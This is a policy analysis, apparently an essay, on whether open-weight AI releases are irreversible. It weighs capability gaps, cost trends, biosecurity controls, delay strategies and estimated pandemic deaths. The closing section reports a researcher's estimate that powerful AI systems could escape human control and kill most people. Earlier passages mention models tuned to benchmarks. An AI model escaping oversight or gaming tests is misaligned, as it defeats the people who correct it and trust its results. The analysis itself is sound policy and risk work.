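B's release date may also depend on A. A competitor might publish B because A had taken its customers, or might train B partly on A's answers. In either case, B would have arrived later than January without A, so A's contribution would last longer than the table shows. Developers have an obvious interest in overlooking this possibility.

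Who makes the decision also matters. The company behind A can reasonably treat B as outside its control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. But a government that can restrict both companies can't use B as an excuse for allowing A, because after January the two models together add 20 points, even though neither adds anything if the other is out. "Someone else would have released it" is therefore a weaker argument from a government than from a single company, and weaker still from a group of governments acting together.

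Developers often assess marginal risk, which Zhang describes as how much a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. If the baseline includes only the models available on release day, the comparison attributes 20 points to A but doesn't show whether they last six months or forever.

### How far open models trail closed ones

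If a company published the weights of today's best closed model, the public would get that capability sooner, by roughly the time open models usually take to catch up. Several groups have estimated this gap, and most recent estimates are between three and eight months.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

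CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tends to find a larger gap. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it to be about eight months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

Public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models. On a well-known public set of science questions, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private programming test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work.

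In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months between the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models and frontier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that it has kept shrinking.

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model overall when Moonshot published it in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave it 57 points on its general index, which put it third, level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also reports that it trails those two. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six, and suspected that it does better on benchmarks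 than in practice.

To test hacking ability, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 therefore raised the minimum hacking capability available to everyone, but it remained well below what closed models could do.

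By mid-October, Epoch AI listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ahead of Kimi K3 as the top open-weight model on its hacking index. If that ranking is right, and Z.ai would have released GLM-5.3 at the same time without competition from Kimi K3, then less than three months after Kimi K3's release, the minimum hacking capability available to everyone would have been just as high without it.

These figures don't measure biology capability, and AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The nearest comparison is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which a modified version of the model roughly matched o3 on external biology tests less than four months after o3's release. That test covers only one pair of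 models from one company, and OpenAI had stronger closed models by then.

### Whether "every actor" gets the capability

The largest models need expensive machines, so releasing their weights does not give the capability to every actor, although people who call release irreversible sometimes say it does. Sukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, puts the price of an Nvidia server that can run DeepSeek's largest model at $300,000 to $350,000. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips.

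Anyone who doesn't need privacy can use the model cheaply through a company that already runs it. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. So a student with $50 who doesn't mind a company seeing the questions has access to much more capability than someone with the same $50 who needs to work in secret. Attackers are more likely to need secrecy, which is why hosting and hardware are useful points of control.

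The models that people can run privately are also improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, the score of the best open-weight model that could run on it rose from 10 to 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index. The laptop had barely changed, so almost all of the improvement came from better models and better ways of compressing them.

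In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single gaming graphics card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Osman's company works on local AI, so he has an incentive to be optimistic. Even if he's right, home computers would reach that level about two years after the first closed model did.

The cost of running AI models is falling for everyone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. Some of the saving comes from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running a particular old model won't fall as fast.

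The formula for the floor includes only money, which is just part of what an attacker needs. Zhang describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained biologist with a year to spare will get far more from $10,000 worth of computing than someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Skilled users can narrow this difference by sharing their modified models and software, but they can't share their hands-on laboratory skill. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with leading AI models completed the core tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

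Intent varies even more. Publishing weights doesn't make anyone want to hurt people, but raising the minimum capability increases the number of people who could. Suppose one person in a million would use some capability to cause mass harm. If a thousand people have the capability, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any of them would. If ten million have it, we should expect about ten who would. These numbers are invented, but they show why the minimum capability can matter more than the maximum, and why raising it can be dangerous even if the increase doesn't reach literally every actor.

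### Adaptation buffers

If open models keep catching up and costs keep falling, most capabilities will eventually reach the public. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from this premise in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner separates controls on the most advanced models of the day from controls on a fixed level of capability. The first kind is feasible because the most advanced models always need enormous computing clusters, which governments can find. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and building and running such a model takes less computing each year. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. A government trying to prevent proliferation would then have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

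Training costs have already followed this pattern. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

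Toner wants society to prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability appearing in the leading models and becoming widely available. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing treatments that work against many diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks, though she stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming.

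In 2025, Toner thought the forecast was already clear for models that help novices create known pathogens, which would mean the buffer for that capability had begun. If she was right, more than a year of it has now passed.

Bernardi and colleagues describe preparation more fully. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Society can make harmful use harder to attempt (avoidance), stop an attempt from doing its initial damage (defence), or limit the consequences afterwards (remedy). Their examples come from elections, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but the scheme also fits biology well. Screening DNA orders is avoidance, clean indoor air is defence, and treating the sick is remedy. They want adaptation to complement limits on AI models, not replace them.

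On this view, a release usually changes when the public gets a capability, not whether it does. If a developer releases model A in July, and model B would have made the same capability public the following January, the buffer before public access ends six months early.

### Why the date can matter

Whether six months matters depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous capability at the start of 2027, and work begins immediately on a defence that takes three years. If a public model matches the closed one after six months, potential attackers have two and a half years to use the capability before the defence is ready. If developers hold back equally capable open models for another year, the capability still becomes public, but attackers have only a year and a half.

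If the defence took only three months, it would be ready before either release date, and the delay would achieve nothing. A year's delay also achieves little if nobody uses it to build the defence, because the period of exposure just starts a year later.

This makes the date more important in biology than in most other fields. Open models currently trail closed ones by months, while new vaccines, large stockpiles and better ventilation can take years. DNA screening is faster to set up, but it needs nearly every supplier to take part.

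Even in software, where defences are much quicker, they can arrive too late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement about what this means for open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated and points out that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Delangue's argument is weaker still for biology, where defences are much harder to copy.

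Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several new dangers arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, which would end the buffer without any new release.

Because the date of a release matters, there is reason to delay some releases, but not to withhold them forever. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, while governments invest in preparedness. The delay would then end when the defence was ready. It would still need most of the capable developers to take part, since one that didn't could end the delay for everyone.

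### How permanent a rise in the floor is

Nobody can reverse a rise in the minimum capability available to everyone, because that would mean deleting every copy of the best public model and of any other model that matches it. Hardware controls can limit what someone on a small budget can get from the largest models, but they matter less as smaller models improve.

The floor doesn't fade either, because an old model can still give the same help after better ones appear.

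A defence that offsets the AI capability $1,000 buys in 2026 may not offset what the same money buys in 2028, even if developers publish nothing in between.

The minimum capability available to everyone would often have risen without a particular release, and recent gaps suggest the wait would have been months rather than years. This limits how long any one release makes a difference, most clearly when several companies are close to the same level and free to publish. The argument is much weaker when a model is far ahead of its open competitors, or when the decision is about a rule that would bind all the companies.

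## Which kind of irreversibility the one-way-bet argument needs

Nobody can take back released facts, a released tool or a rise in the capability floor. But the one-way-bet argument needs more than that to show that governments can't safely rely on physical controls alone. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Nobody can withdraw a release.
2. The release adds to what attackers could otherwise do.
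3. Physical controls may fail to contain the addition.
4. Reversing a decision to withhold weights is cheaper than reversing a decision to release them.
5. Withholding the weights would keep the addition from attackers for a useful time.

A permanent release is harmless if it adds nothing. If physical controls reliably contain whatever it adds, a materials-first policy is safe. Withholding a model also achieves very little if attackers can download an equally good one a week later, even though the withheld model would have been the best public model for that week.

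The cost of reversing each decision is the only one of the five answers that doesn't depend on whether we are worried about facts, the tool or the floor, because it is about the decision itself.

The claim that physical controls "may fail" is too vague to test, because any control may fail. If the possibility of failure were enough, the argument would also rule out selling laboratory glassware. Anyone making the argument needs to show that the chance of failure, even if low, is large enough to matter given how many people an attack could kill.

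What we compare the release with also matters. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the alternative to publishing weights is often a closed model that people can use through a service, and warns against assuming that the closed model is safe. If an attacker could trick the hosted model into helping, publishing the weights gives that attacker less than it would if no model were available. That gain may grow later, though, because the developer can fix the hosted model when it discovers the trick.

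### Facts, and the trouble with textbooks

Most of the facts in a model were public before its release, so withholding the model wouldn't keep them from anyone. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, is about the evidence on open models and bioterrorism. 1a3orn argued that before banning open models, we should have evidence that they provide information people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, and that a lack of this information is what stops attackers.

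Without some test like this, the one-way-bet argument would also rule out ever publishing a microbiology textbook. The publisher can't withdraw a textbook once thousands of people have read it. The book teaches some of them things they didn't know, and physical controls might fail to stop the rare reader who means harm. The publisher could always wait another year, but the same reasons for waiting would apply then.

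Textbooks as a whole add some risk, even though a new one adds almost none when a dozen others cover the same material. They teach laboratory work to more people than would otherwise learn it, and some of those people might become attackers. We accept the risk because textbooks also train doctors and vaccine developers. The one-way-bet argument leaves out benefits, so it can't explain why textbooks are acceptable.

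Commenters on 1a3orn's essay *Propaganda or Science* argued about how to take benefits into account. One observed that paper is useful for lab notebooks in a weapons laboratory, and that nobody would ban paper for that reason. This commenter wanted evidence that AI is more useful for making biological weapons than for doing things in general. Another replied that we should ask whether a model helps attackers more than defenders.

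The second reader is right, because a model could help accountants far more than weapon-makers and still be dangerous if nobody can build a defence in time. Textbooks do well in this comparison because a defender needs years of training and a medical system full of trained people, and textbooks help provide both.

The argument is stronger for a few facts, such as an unpublished result or a dangerous conclusion that someone has pieced together from scattered sources. Keeping these private could deny them to attackers until someone else works them out. Some could even weaken physical controls, for instance by revealing a gap. But a rule for such facts would cover very little of what a model contains. Reviewers can also judge a finished result on its own, as the NSABB did with the flu papers, without deciding anything about model weights.

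A worry that people will later use a released model to produce such results is a worry about a tool. The common reply that a model is more than a library is also about a tool. One commenter on the essay compared spending hours reading about how to build a web application with asking ChatGPT to build it. The facts are the same in both cases, but the person does less work with ChatGPT.

So an argument based on released facts either counts against publishing textbooks or applies only to rare results. Either way, it gives us little reason to treat releasing weights differently from other kinds of publication.

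### A tool that helps people past the controls

It is less clear how much a released tool adds. In trials so far, AI greatly helped novices with biology tasks on a computer but did not significantly change whether they completed the core laboratory tasks. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that this kind of uplift is hard to measure because biological data are noisy and tacit knowledge plays a role, and that this makes it hard to set a credible baseline.

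Even a good measurement on release day wouldn't be enough, because people can improve the model later. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change, including changes to a model's tools, but if the weights were already published, an alarming result would come too late to restrict them.

A release also makes physical controls more important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats model safeguards and DNA order screening as separate layers of defence. A release removes much of the first layer, so screening, which still works as before, has to stop more attempts by itself.

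Whether it can do so depends on what the model helps people with. If a model is good at explaining why an experiment failed, more people will get as far as needing controlled materials, and the controls will stop the same share of them as before. But if the model also helps people get past the controls, that share falls.

A small drop in the share of attempts that controls stop matters more when the controls are strong. If controls stop 95% of otherwise successful attempts and a tool reduces that to 90%, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 10%, and the number of successful attacks doubles. The same five-point drop from 50% to 45% would increase successful attacks by only a tenth. Materials-first policy relies on strong controls, so it is especially vulnerable to a tool that weakens them.

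Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, treats this kind of help as a separate danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) distinguishes an AI system that can coach someone through laboratory work from one that can help plan an attack, including getting past defences such as DNA screening. A developer that tests only for laboratory coaching could therefore miss the ability that matters most to materials-first policy.

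According to CSIS, the controls could fall behind if an AI system designed something new. American rules list 63 regulated agents and toxins, or about 150 including export-controlled items, and screening that relies on such lists may miss a new design. CSIS said in 2025 that designing such a thing was considerably beyond the best AI systems of the time. It recommended screening that uses AI to judge what an ordered sequence might do. So the controls can improve too, although somebody has to pay for the improvement and persuade suppliers to adopt it.

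Other critics doubt that the controls cover enough. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that governments don't tightly control mail-order DNA, so a lack of expertise has been the main barrier. If that's right, improving people's expertise removes that barrier. Amodei goes further in his July statement for Anthropic. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help people make pandemic weapons from widely available materials. Checking orders would do little to stop an attacker who only needed things that thousands of ordinary customers buy.

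This is a worry about future models. There is more evidence that models can coach people than that they can help people defeat physical controls. But if a model turned out after its release to be able to help defeat those controls too, better coaching and weaker controls would multiply each other's effect.

Some people who want governments to start with physical controls hold a similar view. They think these controls work when a dangerous step needs visible inputs and takes long enough for the authorities to intervene, but would fail if making a weapon became cheap, fast and hard to detect. They regard open-weight release as the strongest objection to relying on physical controls alone, because by the time anyone observed misuse, it might be too late to restrict the model.

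They would set a higher bar for publishing weights than for offering a model through a service, but they don't conclude that developers should keep advanced models closed forever. Arguing for this higher bar is the most defensible use of irreversibility in the debate.

### Who withholding delays

Withholding a model only works if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers this group by group. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, but a small hospital's security team usually can't. Withholding can therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

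Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If a developer publishes the model now, the capability this adds for a group at a later time *t*, compared with withholding it, is on average:

*added capability = q × e^(−λt)*

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group and *λ* is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so the average wait for a substitute is 1/*λ*. In Commey's illustrative case, that wait is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 for defenders. The chance of still having no substitute after one year is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. After three years, it is 6% and 12%. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps the defenders more than the attackers at either date.

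Amateurs, by contrast, may find substitutes at a rate close to zero, as Commey supposes of the group the paper calls opportunistic attackers. If so, a release gives them almost the full benefit however far ahead we look. This matters for biology because Righetti expects AI to help people without expert training most. Experts and moderately well-resourced groups can plausibly manage without it. Withholding the weights would therefore delay the attackers who gain most from the model.

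But withholding weights delays access only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Amateurs who can't steal weights can still download them, so a competitor's open release would end the delay for amateurs and experts on the same day.

Giving defenders early access is one way to use the delay. Commey notes that a head start helps only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. A software company might manage that in weeks, but for vaccines or better ventilation, early access would have to come years ahead.

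Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, so the mathematics alone can't determine which to choose. Anyone using Commey's model must also supply an estimate of how bad it is to be unable to recall the weights. Commey does show which quantities people should estimate before they claim that withholding the weights gains time.

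### One release or every release

The capability floor makes the one-way-bet argument harder for a single company to use, because withholding a model keeps the floor down only until someone else publishes an equally good one, often within months.

When less skilled people become more capable, more of them can make a serious attempt. Physical controls may still stop the same share of attempts, but more will get past them, so a policy that looked adequate for a few skilled attackers may not be adequate for many mediocre ones. For example, if controls stop nine attempts in ten and the number of attempts rises from ten to a hundred, ten get past the controls instead of one.

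A rule for all developers has a better chance of keeping the addition from attackers for a useful time, because the next company can't publish an equivalent. But it would also have to cover developers in other countries, and would get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up, which is another reason to look at releases together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and concludes that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of risk before they assess individual increases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise rejects using a developer's previous open release as the only baseline for its next one.

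A fixed limit solves this problem only if someone can enforce it. Once the public models have reached the limit, a company can't bring the total back down by withholding its next model. The floor is therefore a much stronger reason to limit all developers than to limit one. The main exception is a company with a large lead, which can keep the floor lower for long enough to build a defence by withholding its model.

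The 2025 safety report points out that better defences can also keep total risk down while models improve. Supporters of materials-first policy could accept everything said here about the floor and still prefer to focus on those defences, especially if they doubt that governments would ever agree on a global limit.

The table gives the results for the four premises that depend on what the release leaves behind.

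| Premise | Released facts | Reusable tool | Capability floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it | True once many people have read them | True, including for modified versions | True unless every equally good public model disappears |
| It adds to what attackers could otherwise do | Mostly false, because most were already public | Depends on the model, and may become true after release | True only if the model beats every public one for some budget |
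| Physical controls may fail to contain the addition | Weak, except for facts that reveal gaps in the controls | Strong if the tool helps people past the controls | Strong if many more people can make an attempt |
| Withholding keeps it from attackers for a useful time | Mostly false, except for new results | True for attackers who can't get an equivalent | Often only months for one release, but longer for a limit on all developers |

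The one-way-bet argument is strongest when it is about the tool. We can then use the floor to work out how much of the danger one developer could prevent by waiting.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ten people a year attempt a serious biological attack. Without any controls, each attempt would have a 0.1% chance of success, and physical controls stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is:

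*attempts × chance of success without controls × share that the controls miss*

This gives 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one successful attack every 200 years on average. Now a developer publishes a model that makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed.

| Situation | Chance of success without controls | Share stopped by controls | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005 |
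| After the release, same controls | 1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| After the release, strong controls | 1% | 95% | 0.005 |
| After the release, controls that can reach only 80% | 1% | 80% | 0.02 |
| No release, strong controls | 0.1% | 95% | 0.0005 |

With the same controls, the release raises the expected number to one every 20 years. If the government can tighten the controls until they stop 95%, the risk returns to where it started. The controls have then offset the release, in the sense used earlier, although the model is still public.

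If the controls can't get beyond 80%, the risk stays at four times its original level. The one-way-bet argument is about this case, in which the model remains available, the best controls anyone can build don't fully offset the added risk, and an extra 0.015 expected attacks a year continue indefinitely.

In the last row, the government introduces the strong controls without the release, and the risk falls to 0.0005, a tenth of its level with both. So even if the controls fully offset the release, society loses the improvement in safety they would otherwise have brought. This loss counts against the release only if the government would have tightened the controls without being frightened into it by the release.

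Delay also matters. Suppose the government can reach 95% but takes three years, during which the controls still stop only half. Each of those years adds 0.045 expected attacks, for a total of 0.135, or roughly a one-in-eight chance of an extra successful attack. Such a delay is plausible. Ryan Greenblatt observed in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that much better DNA screening could reduce the risk from open models, but such defences weren't in place.

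If another company would have published an equally good model a year later, only the first year's damage, 0.045, is due to this release. The first company could not have prevented the other 0.09. A government that could have stopped both companies should count all 0.135.

The same reasoning applies if controls can never get beyond 80%. The extra danger is permanent, but the first company's release accounts for only one year of it. Two people who disagree about whether a release does permanent damage can therefore both be right if one means the danger that remains and the other means the part that a single decision caused.

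### How the example compares with real forecasts

A tenfold effect is large. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Laboratory success is one of several things an attacker needs, so a tenfold increase in it needn't lead to ten times as many successful attacks.

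Experts have nevertheless forecast that more capable AI would substantially increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but only to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

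The package of measures that almost cancelled the increase covered both models and materials. It required leading models to stay closed and resist attempts to get around their safeguards, and it made screening of DNA orders and customers mandatory. The 0.4% forecast therefore shows what experts expected from both kinds of control together. It doesn't support the claim that a materials-first policy could get the same result from screening while leaving releases unrestricted.

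Righetti estimates a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. If AI could both coach people in the laboratory and help them plan, and nobody added new safeguards, the annual chance would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Eleven reviewers, a mix of experts and experienced forecasters, gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

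These are judgements about events with almost no history, and some of the experts' other forecasts have proved wrong. Most of those surveyed expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The figures are still useful for checking the example's invented tenfold rise in risk. They suggest a four- to sevenfold rise under fairly demanding assumptions, so tenfold is high but not absurd.

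### Buytaert's two-part test

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing system Drupal, proposes a test for when to block a release. He describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights, but says the strongest argument for restricting them is that release is effectively irreversible. He would still allow publication by default and put obligations on whoever controls each later step, such as the company that connects a model to its customers' data.

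Buytaert wants a government to have clear evidence of two things before it blocks a release. The first is that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. The second is that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of just moving access to another country or channel.

These questions cover what the release adds and whether withholding it would keep that from attackers. Buytaert considers the controls separately. He would support a block only if product safeguards and rules on use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. He doesn't mention DNA screening, but it fits easily among the measures a government should consider first. His test rightly doesn't treat irreversibility alone as a reason to block a release. A harmless model is just as hard to recall as a dangerous one, and he would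 let developers publish the harmless one.

In the numerical example, the answer to Buytaert's first question is clearly yes. The answer to the second depends on how many companies the government can stop. A government that can stop only one company prevents 0.045 expected attacks, or a third of the damage done while the controls are weak. One that can also stop the next company prevents all of that damage.

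The test can fail when a government applies it to one release at a time. If several companies are about to publish similar models, the government could conclude for each one that blocking it would only send people to another. It would then approve them all, and the floor would rise just as it would have with no test. The government could avoid this by asking whether a rule for the whole group would reduce the danger.

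The demand for clear evidence is harder to fix. Buytaert said that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier, though he thought it was only a matter of time. That lack of evidence could mean either that the models are safe or that nobody has tested them well enough. Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of having the tenfold effect in the example, and otherwise has no effect. Over the three years before the controls improve, releasing it would add 0.0135 expected attacks, nearly as many as the 0.015 expected without it. Under Buytaert's test, the developer could still publish, because a one-in-ten chance isn't clear evidence.

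Someone who accepts the one-way-bet argument would want the developer to wait for better tests. Waiting is reasonable if the tests take a month and could change the decision, but much less so if nobody has said what result would be good enough, since the developer could then wait for years while patients, researchers and small companies do without the model.

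## Whether the alternatives can be reversed

A developer that withholds its weights can reverse that decision in an afternoon, because the file is on its own servers and works as well as it did when training ended. The fourth premise of the one-way-bet argument, that withholding is easier to reverse than release, is plainly true of the file itself. But some of what happens while the file stays private is harder to undo, and so are some of the laws a government might pass to keep it private.

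### What a late release can't give back

A company can reverse a decision to withhold a model without undoing the effects of the delay. Suppose it withholds a model in 2026 and publishes it in 2028. In the meantime, a hospital that wanted to run the model on its own machines has signed a five-year contract with a closed provider and trained its staff on that provider's tools. In 2028 the hospital is still bound by that contract and has little use for a two-year-old model. A start-up that meant to build a product on the weights may have closed.

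Researchers also lose time when a company withholds a model's weights. With the weights, people outside the company can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and test versions that don't refuse requests. Most hosted services allow little of this. If the research would have made the next generation of models safer, releasing the weights after developers have trained that generation is too late.

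The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, since a company that hosts a model decides what people may do with it. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks such ownership could determine whether people live like independent farmers or like serfs. He accepts that people could stay independent without open weights, but expects the ways to do so to be fewer and harder.

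All these losses are small if people can download another model that is almost as good, but withholding then does little to stop attackers either. A rule that binds every developer would deprive everyone else of much more, so its supporters can't defend it by pointing to how little is lost when a single company delays a release.

### When a government does the withholding

Laws are usually harder to reverse than company policies because repealing them takes votes. This worry is central to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of expected but undemonstrated harms, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more extraordinary the measure, the stronger they think its justification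 should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to grow until they cover hosted services as well as open weights. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers may travel. If supporters can't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan think we should expect their demands to escalate as models improve.

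They also doubt that the powers would be temporary. AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and each new one would raise the same questions, whereas governments didn't have to rebuild the system for controlling nuclear weapons every few years. A response to one risk could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish. They cite the FBI as a precedent, since its surveillance expanded partly because of the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite.

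One reply is that a rule can be narrow and temporary. Congress could limit only models that show a specified dangerous ability in a test, and have the limit lapse after two years unless Congress renews it. This would remove much of the first feature and all of the third, but it would still burden developers for what attackers might do.

The record on whether such rules end is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe how the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. The government lifted its June 2026 export order against Anthropic in less than three weeks, and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule within four months. Large companies wanted all of these restrictions gone, and many of them would oppose a limit on open weights.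 But Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then kept extending some of them until 2020.

If a government adopts a narrow rule and a foreign company publishes an equivalent model six months later, the government can let the rule lapse or try to widen it. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that it will widen the rule. They also worry that a government relying on restrictions may neglect other defences. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train would then do more damage than if the restrictions had never existed.

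So the fourth premise holds for a company's decision to wait and, less securely, for a law that expires unless renewed. It is weakest for an open-ended licensing system, which could outlast the danger that justified it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that mild measures can give defenders more time, and their objections count much less against a short delay that a government uses to prepare.

### Greenblatt's estimate

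In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the deaths that open models might cause against what the world would lose without them. He estimated that releasing the weights of models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world where nobody releases such weights and closed models of the same ability have good safeguards.

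Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from Covid-19 at around 30 million, and thought open models at this level would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1%. Multiplying the two gives:

*30,000,000 deaths × 0.001 a year = 30,000 deaths a year*

For this route alone to reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about a third of a percent. Pandemics worse than Covid-19 could also account for part of the difference, since Greenblatt stresses that a few of the possible death tolls are enormous. He also considers the possibility that heavy news coverage of an early AI-assisted attack might lead others to imitate it, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

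Greenblatt called his figure quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many would-be attackers are even slightly competent. He believed relevant experts would give similar numbers. But Righetti's central estimate implies about 12,000 extra deaths a year from lone attackers and very small groups, roughly an eighth of Greenblatt's figure. The two estimates cover different sets of attackers, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on judgement.

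Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which put the cost of 100,000 deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For ordinary benefits to outweigh that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a service. Greenblatt doubted that the benefits were that large. If biological weapons were the only serious danger from AI, he would consider these releases harmful on balance.

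But he worries more about AI takeover, in which very powerful AI systems escape human control and perhaps kill most or all people. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that number by one part in a thousand would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, more than the million deaths open models would cause over ten years at 100,000 a year.

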